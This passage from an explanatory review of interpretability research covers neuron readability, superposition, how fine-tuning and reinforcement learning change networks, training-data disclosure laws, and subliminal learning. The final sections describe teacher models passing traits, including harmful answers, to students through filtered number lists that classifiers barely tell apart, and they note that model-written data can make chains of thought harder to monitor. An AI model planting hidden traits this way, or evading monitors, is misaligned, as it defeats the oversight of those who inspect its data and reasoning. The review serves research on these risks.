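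Six models are too few to show that there is no relationship between capability and interpretability. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.8 to count as significant. The correlations ran from −0.48 to −0.60 for classification and from −0.54 to −0.77 for dividing images into regions. All six are negative, and −0.77 would be a strong correlation if it held up in a larger sample. Only the object-grouping results were close to zero. The study shows that equally capable models can differ a good deal in interpretability, but it can't rule out that more capable models tend to have less recognisable features.

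The foundation models were also trained on different data from the other two. Choosing features by their importance for classifying photographs may favour models trained on category labels. The SAEs for ViT-B and the foundation models all had 7,680 features, and if a foundation model represents more concepts than that, its SAE may have merged some of them.

Locality, the degree to which a feature fires in a confined part of the image, predicted interpretability much better. The researchers measured it with the Hoyer index,

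$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $x$ lists the feature's strength at each of $n$ pixels. In an image of four pixels, a feature that fires on only one has an index of 1, a feature that fires equally on two has 0.59, and a feature that fires equally on all four has 0. The models' average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. One might expect a concentrated feature to be easier to click on, but people also described such features better, so the clicking task can't be the whole explanation.

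Models whose broad similarity judgements matched people's more closely also had more recognisable features, though this correlation was significant on only one of two datasets. The researchers tested 27 correlations, so one or two could have been significant by chance. The correlation with locality is the least likely to be due to chance.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models' features tend to blend an object with its surroundings, which may help the model but gives people nothing definite to look for. DINOv3 is an encouraging exception, because part of its training objective explicitly promotes local features. It is one of the most capable of the six models, and its features were nearly nine points easier to locate than DINOv2's. But no one has yet trained the same model with and without that part of the objective and tested people on both versions.

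### What are the neurons of a language model for?

Early attempts to explain the neurons of language models went badly. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had one language model read text on which a neuron fired and write an explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real activations. Even by their most generous measure, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported more encouraging results. It used probes limited to a few neurons and found some neurons with one clear meaning and others that seemed to share features in superposition.

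Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers can already understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activations, because the two can have different jobs. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so that would still leave 65,000 to 130,000 poles unexplained.

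Cammarata warns against taking the 90 per cent too literally. The figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. One neuron fires strongly on text about the *Titanic*, and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also attributed unrelated jobs to it, but on inspection the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

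The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two estimates, so the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't show that stronger models have clearer neurons. Testing that would require applying the same method to weak and strong models. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi-K3 and other very large models, which suggests that size alone doesn't make neurons unreadable.

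### A rival to superposition

Cammarata's second argument concerns why some neurons seem to have several meanings. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and other researchers took such neurons as evidence of superposition. If a network packs features together only because they rarely occur at the same time, an analyst can learn almost nothing about one feature from the other things the neuron responds to. The analyst then has to train an SAE or something similar before studying the network.

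Cammarata proposes that most such neurons grow by "recursive generalization", starting with one pattern and adding related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things, even though each step in its growth made sense. Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay.

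The two accounts make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, more unrelated features should have to share neurons when a network has fewer of them. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller networks had broader concepts instead. For example, a small network might have a single neuron for cars where a larger one would have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

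Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools. The essay reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret when the design is improved but the size and training data stay the same. Researchers had originally introduced these design changes to help deep layers learn, so in this case the same changes improved both learning and interpretability. Cammarata describes the essay as informal, and a test like Colin and colleagues' on the old and new versions would be stronger evidence than a researcher's own reading of the neurons.

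Cammarata also re-examined the circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which introduced superposition to the field. A car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered it from the combination. Cammarata now says nothing in the network uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

None of this rules out superposition, which researchers have demonstrated in small artificial networks where they know the true features. But Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most such work assumes sparse, uncorrelated features. In real text, the *Titanic* and steam engines often appear together, so training may favour putting them on the same neuron.

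Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs more compression. A conventional 60-layer transformer has about four MLP neurons per layer for every dimension of its residual stream, or 240 across all layers, and they all communicate through that stream. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, analysts could study the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need other methods, such as SAEs, for the residual stream.

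### Testing the neurons

Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper on one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers first set to zero the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the MLPs selected for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

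They then traced what makes each neuron fire and what later parts of the model do with its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model could use the description to distinguish text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy. The description "legal language" would pass it even for a neuron that fires only on the word "pursuant", because random text is rarely legal. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation at each token from its description. The researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the predicted values for its strong activations, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. They could also use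 the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers, provides related evidence. It examines what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it fires on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

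### More neurons to read

Even if individual neurons are legible, a larger model may use too many of them for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

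| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. If each neuron had a ten-word description, a complete account of one token in the largest Gemma model would take nearly three million words. This overstates the practical problem, because a real analysis would concentrate on the few neurons that matter for a particular question. But it shows that a model can become harder to understand as a whole even if its individual neurons stay just as easy to recognise.

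The same work also gives reason to doubt how sparse Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues left out one MLP that every token passes through, and including it raises the share of active neurons their procedure keeps from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. This does not test Cammarata's estimate that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to check separately.

Other researchers think that readable neurons would change less than the essay suggests. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because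 identifying what a neuron does doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders don't know whether the methods work on the laboratories' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over.

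### The untrained-network test

A convincing explanation of a feature doesn't prove that the network learned anything. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising the weights of image networks barely changed the pictures produced by some popular heatmap methods. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and an automated explainer rated many of the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models.

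This can happen because a random network still preserves much of its input. It gives every occurrence of "Colosseum" the same starting vector, so some random neuron will fire on that word more than on most others. The explanation "fires on Colosseum" would be accurate and predict the neuron's activations on new text, but it would describe a pattern in the text that the network hadn't learned to use. Explainers also see mainly the strongest examples, and a person or a language model can usually find some theme in twenty selected sentences.

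The basic control is to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. A stricter version keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them, which shows how much of the score comes from the vocabulary alone. Researchers can also explain random directions in the trained network to test whether neurons are special, as Tigges and colleagues do. They should test each description on near misses as well as random text, so that "legal language" fails if the neuron fires only on "pursuant". Switching the neuron off then shows whether the model relies on it.

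When weak and strong models are compared, each needs its own baseline, for the same reason that ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 did. Suppose an explainer succeeds on 70 per cent of neurons in a small model and 60 per cent in an untrained copy of it, and on 75 per cent of neurons in a large model and 72 per cent in an untrained copy of that one. Training then accounts for ten percentage points in the small model and only three in the large one.

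## What does fine-tuning change inside a network?

A weak model and a strong one are easiest to compare when the strong one was fine-tuned from the weak one. The base model and its fine-tuned version have the same layers and most of the same training, so researchers can look directly at what fine-tuning changed. If it strengthened existing mechanisms, most of what they know about the base model still applies, but if it built new ones, they have to study those from scratch.

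Several tests can tell the two apart. Researchers can copy activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model while both process the same text. If the base model then does as well as the fine-tuned one, the copied part contains the improvement, and the rest of the base model could already use it. Researchers can also prune neurons from the fine-tuned model to see whether its old behaviour comes back, or probe its activations for answers it no longer gives. Finally, they can briefly retrain it on the original task. If it relearns the task much faster than a model that never had the ability learns it, fine-tuning probably hid the ability rather than removing it.

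### Early evidence for reuse

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used pruning, probing and reverse training to study small transformers whose abilities the researchers had chosen. One model had learned mainly to count the letter *a* in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one, and it seems to have done so. After the researchers pruned 5 to 15 neurons, the model counted *a* well again and became worse at counting *b*. They call such a small addition on top of an old ability a wrapper.

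The strings made a wrapper an unusually easy solution, because the network only had to add one to the old count. The result also depended on a low learning rate. When the rate was ten times higher, a probe read the old count less accurately.

Jain and colleagues then ran a test closer to ordinary language, using models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists and later trained them to write twists again. In one version, the fine-tuned model and a control whose pretraining data contained no twists both wrote twists in 12 per cent of their stories before this later training. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56 per cent of its stories and the control in 31 per cent.

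In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a full-sized language model, Llama-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models had to remember which of seven boxes held which object. After reading "The apple is in Box F" and six similar statements, a model had to complete "Box F contains the". The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task alone, and tested the same heads in the fine-tuned models with the remaining heads frozen at their average output.

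| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a low-rank update | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The identified heads also did the same jobs in every model. Some located the right box in the text, and others used that position to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B, it did as well as the fine-tuned model.

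This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models reuse the original circuit, but the circuit also grew. When the researchers ran a new search on the two arithmetic-trained models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same kinds of jobs as the original ones, so the explanation hardly changed, but tracing the whole circuit meant checking more than twice as many heads.

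### When the base model cannot do the task

Llama-7B was already far better than chance at the box task before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that this makes fine-tuning more likely to reuse existing mechanisms, so they chose arithmetic tasks that their base models mostly failed. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 18.3 to 79.2 per cent.

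Wang and colleagues extracted circuits at successive points in training and found that the connections changed two to three times as much as the components they joined. The new connections were mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits largely by rewiring existing parts.

The ratio is weaker evidence of rewiring than it looks. An edge disappears from a circuit when either of the nodes it connects does, so if a tenth of the nodes dropped out at random, about 19 per cent of the edges would go too. The circuits from before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret, because they closely reproduced the behaviour of a base model that mostly gave wrong answers.

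Work on larger models suggests that the source of the training text matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), researchers steered base models with vectors for different kinds of reasoning step and measured how much this narrowed the gap to a reasoning model. Steering closed the most of the gap when the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning, and the researchers had to steer only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. It closed less when the reasoning model had learned by imitating a stronger reasoner, even at 32 billion parameters. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation can teach it new ones.

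Reinforcement learning can still produce new combinations. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), models carried a skill over to a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context, though 1 per cent was enough. They mostly repeated reasoning patterns from the familiar context on short problems, but produced more patterns of their own on problems with 11 to 20 operations.

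### Low-rank updates

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. They freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and train a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The developer chooses a small rank $r$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

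At rank 1, $A$ and $B$ are each a single direction, and the update adds $B$ to the output in proportion to the input's component along $A$. This is like the steering described earlier, except that its strength depends on the input. An analyst can study these two vectors instead of 16.8 million separate changes. At higher ranks the analysis is less simple, partly because many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ give the same product.

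A low rank can be enough for a narrow skill. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model at rank 8, they trained 0.44 per cent as many weights as in full fine-tuning, and the model scored 78.3 per cent on the addition task, compared with 79.2 per cent after full fine-tuning. On number sequences, it scored only 79.6 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent, and needed rank 32 to catch up. A low-rank update doesn't guarantee a simpler mechanism, though. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it, on the same arithmetic data, and both ended up with the larger circuit for tracking boxes.

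### How far do the weights move?

Imitation usually changes far more weights than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while imitation left only 6 to 15 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86 per cent of its weights unchanged through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed before, they got almost exactly the same models.

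Reinforcement learning changed few weights, but these were spread evenly over nearly all layers, so an analyst can't narrow the search to a few layers. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. Training the model to imitate examples also changed few weights when the examples were its own successful attempts.

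Part of the difference comes from rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format that drops any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 0.5 can move by 0.001 in training and still look unchanged in the published model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains most of the effect this way, and cites a finding that it disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allowed for rounding more carefully and counted 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after imitation. The gap is real, but weights reported as unchanged have often changed slightly.

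Imitation and reinforcement learning also change a network's weights differently. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), imitation substantially alters the final matrix that turns activations into words, and reinforcement learning does not. The logit lens should therefore use an imitation-trained model's own matrix rather than its base model's. *ISO* (2026) compares the singular values of two models trained from Qwen2.5-14B. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Imitating a teacher changed them systematically, while reinforcement learning barely changed them.

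When a developer trains a model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, imitation accounts for most of the total change in the weights. *GRRR* (2026) found that the later reinforcement learning moved the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the earlier change. When both methods instead started from the same base model, their changes were noticeably more aligned. Without that comparison, the first result would mean little, because unrelated directions in a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

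Researchers disagree about how simple the reinforcement-learning update is. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, but rank counts every direction of change, however tiny. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that a single direction in each matrix, once scaled up, produced most of the gain in reasoning. The other directions together made up most of the change, and the paper links them to safety and robustness. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that even LoRA updates with a rank of 128 or more concentrated on a few directions during reinforcement learning.

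### One dictionary for two models

Counting weights doesn't tell an analyst which concepts a model has gained. For that, researchers use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and gives each feature $j$ a single strength $f_j$. It then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate set of directions:

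$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction in each model and $b$ is a constant vector. If a feature's direction has length zero in the base model but not in the chat model, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of these features only appear to be new. The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty of $\lambda f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ for each feature. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 1. Keeping the base model's share adds 0.4 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.16 to the squared error. The crosscoder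 therefore drops the base model's share, and an old concept that fine-tuning strengthened looks new.

A second error is that the crosscoder can store a shared concept as two features, one for each model, because the penalty is the same as for one shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly separate features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their check, Latent Scaling, finds what multiple of a supposedly new feature best fits each model's activations. In the example above, the multiple for the base model would be 0.4 times the one for the chat model, which shows that the base model already had the concept. They also replaced the penalty with a version of the top-k rule, which removed most of the false results.

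On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the corrected crosscoder found features that fire when a user says something false, asks about the model's own feelings, or makes certain kinds of harmful request. To test whether such features mattered, the researchers took the 3,176 that looked most specific to the chat model and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first words of a reply, the more specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent.

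Over full replies, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than all its features did. Minder and colleagues also can't tell a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text.

Later work has extended the method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared a base model with two versions of it, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Both versions shared most of their features with the base and differed mainly in the few features found in only one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models with different designs, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

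Results about a few special features need to be reproducible when researchers retrain the crosscoder. In tests on Pythia 1.4B, only 3 to 4 per cent of the 50 leading features reappeared with a different random seed, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The cause was one direction with extremely large activations. When the researchers handled that direction separately, 83 to 93 per cent reappeared.

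### Do old dictionaries still fit?

Training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for every fine-tuned model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse one trained on the base model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) measured how much the loss rose when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. The rise was 0.8631 for the base version of Gemma 2 2B, on which the SAE had been trained, and 0.8860 for the chat version. The SAE fits both models about equally, but neither very well, since a rise of that size multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. The test also used web pages, on which a chat model is likely to behave much like its base model.

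*Gemma Scope* (2024) tested SAEs on replies written by the 9-billion-parameter chat model and found that the base model's SAEs did almost as well as those trained on the chat model. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features activate and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next word. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found similar transfer in a text diffusion model, Dream-7B, at every layer tested except the deepest.

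Reinforcement learning also seems to leave the SAE's dictionary largely intact. *SAEPO* (2026) gave the same mathematics and code to Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after training. The cosine similarity between the activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them stayed around 0.95. Of the 1,000 features that fired most often in the base model, 94.3 to 97.1 per cent were still among the top 1,000 after training.

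A high similarity can be misleading when one number dominates the activations. If an SAE turns (100, 3, 4) into (100, 0, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.999, although the SAE has lost everything but the largest number. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar case in the image model DINOv2, where an SAE left only 1.3 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3 per cent once the researchers excluded the dominant direction. The overlap in frequent features is therefore more convincing than the similarity score. Neither measure would reveal a rare new feature, because the old dictionary has no entry for it, and a hidden trait could depend on one.

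### Predicting the mechanism in advance

If fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms, researchers should be able to find the important components beforehand and train only those. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) argues that this often fails because the important components change during training. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, August 2026) tries to predict the later mechanism from the earlier weights.

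They first fine-tune the model very slightly, on 1 per cent of the data at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate. This gives a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, which they extend $K$ times further in the same direction. If $E(\theta)$ is a component's effect on the answer and $S(\theta)$ is the rate at which that effect changes with the weights, their prediction is

$$E(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

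They average the rates of change at the start and at the projected end, then multiply that average by the distance. If the rate rises from 2 to 4 over a distance of 3, the effect grows by 9.

The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B with four simple language tasks, comparing the predicted 50 most important components with those of a fully fine-tuned model. The prediction got 28 to 36 per cent of them right, compared with 18 to 24 per cent for the base model's own top 50. This is an improvement, but the prediction still missed about two thirds of the components. It also used more than the earlier weights, because the researchers used fully fine-tuned models to find a suitable range of $K$ for each task.

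The method worked much better as a guide to training. The model scored 100 per cent on arithmetic with two to five digits when the predicted components received more LoRA capacity, and 83.5 per cent when the base model's components guided the training. A simpler approach, ranking the components after the small trial run, gave 99.6 per cent but did much worse on harder sums. Every task had a single-token answer, so it is unclear whether the method would work for long replies or reinforcement learning.

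The low overlap is compatible with Prakash and colleagues' finding that the old circuit still works after fine-tuning, because a circuit can remain sufficient for most of a task while other components become more important. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old heads could still perform the task, while Chen and colleagues tested whether the same components ranked highest. Analysts need both tests to understand how a fine-tuned model reaches its answers.

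### Which models become harder to interpret?

Ordinary chat training and moderate reinforcement learning seem to leave a network's internals nearly as interpretable as before. Features found in the base model mostly still describe the fine-tuned one, and the main new question is what triggers the mechanisms the base model already had. Imitating a stronger model, or learning a task that the base model fails, is more likely to make earlier explanations outdated. Whether those explanations still hold is probably easier to predict from how much the training text differs from what the model would already write than from the name of the training method.

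When fine-tuning makes an explanation of a model outdated, a new explanation may be no harder to find than the first. Minder and colleagues found the chat model's new features highly interpretable, and nobody has tested whether people recognise a model's features less well after fine-tuning. The best evidence that fine-tuned models are harder to explain is the growth from 72 to 175 heads in Prakash and colleagues' models, which was measured on only one task.

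These findings may not hold for much longer reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the number of altered weights grows as this training continues. Most of the evidence on features also comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Even where the features stay the same, training can change how much of its reasoning a model writes down.

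## What can a model learn from data that no one can inspect?

If the training text largely determines how much fine-tuning changes a network, anyone trying to interpret the network needs to know what that text was. Usually only the developer knows, and in some cases even the developer couldn't tell from reading the text what the model would learn.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures a company's transparency by the number of points it earns on 100 questions about what it publishes. The 13 companies averaged 40.69, compared with an average of 58 in 2024. The researchers replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, so the drop partly reflects a harder test.

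Five questions cover the training data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether anyone could recreate it. Twelve more cover how the company acquired the data. The table shows the percentage of the points for these questions that some of the companies earned.

| Company | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
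| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, the lowest-scoring topic in the index. Meta and DeepSeek publish their models' weights but disclosed only one of the five properties, dataset size. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to stay silent, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. IBM's perfect score suggests that a company can disclose much more if it wants to.

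Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

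By August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 public summaries of training data and thought another 20 were missing, according to its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, though they are meant to list the main ones in the official template. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

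California's law AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces, lists twelve things that developers must describe, including the sources or owners of their datasets and whether they used synthetic data. xAI sued to block the law, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that a court refused a preliminary injunction. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

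Both laws cover fine-tuning data but require developers to disclose little about it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the most detail about public datasets and scraped web pages, which are used mainly for pretraining. Fine-tuning data more often comes from contractors, licensing deals, users' conversations or other models. Developers have to name a private dataset from a third party only if its use is already public knowledge, and for synthetic data they mainly have to name or describe the model that generated it. They never have to give the exact mix of sources. Reinforcement learning may not have a fixed dataset to describe, because the model generates its own attempts during training.

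### What the hidden data is worth

Developers use model-written data because it works well. In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared mostly with its much larger model R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek released the fine-tuned model's weights but not the 800,000 examples, so outsiders can measure the gain but cannot study the text that produced it.

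OpenAI found that model-written data can also make a student model's chain of thought harder to monitor. More surprisingly, the student can pick up a teacher model's traits from text that never mentions them.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

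The same thing happened when the training data was computer code or chains of thought, and when the teacher gave harmful answers instead of loving owls. It mostly didn't happen when the teacher and student were different models.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the number experiment with ten animals, then extends it to actors and politicians. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, of which the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, one Qwen student named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a control student trained on an ordinary model's lists.

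A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A stronger classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists would have little chance of telling them apart.

The effect varied widely. Students of Qwen teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers did. Lists of single digits carried traits better than lists of three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal. Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

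### Why a student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step on some objective. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The student also improves on the teacher's objective, unless the two steps are exactly perpendicular.

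The main idea takes only a few lines of algebra. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta_T$ the teacher's change. For an input $x$, let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's list of output scores. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each score changes when each weight does. For a small change, the teacher's scores are

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J\Delta_T.$$

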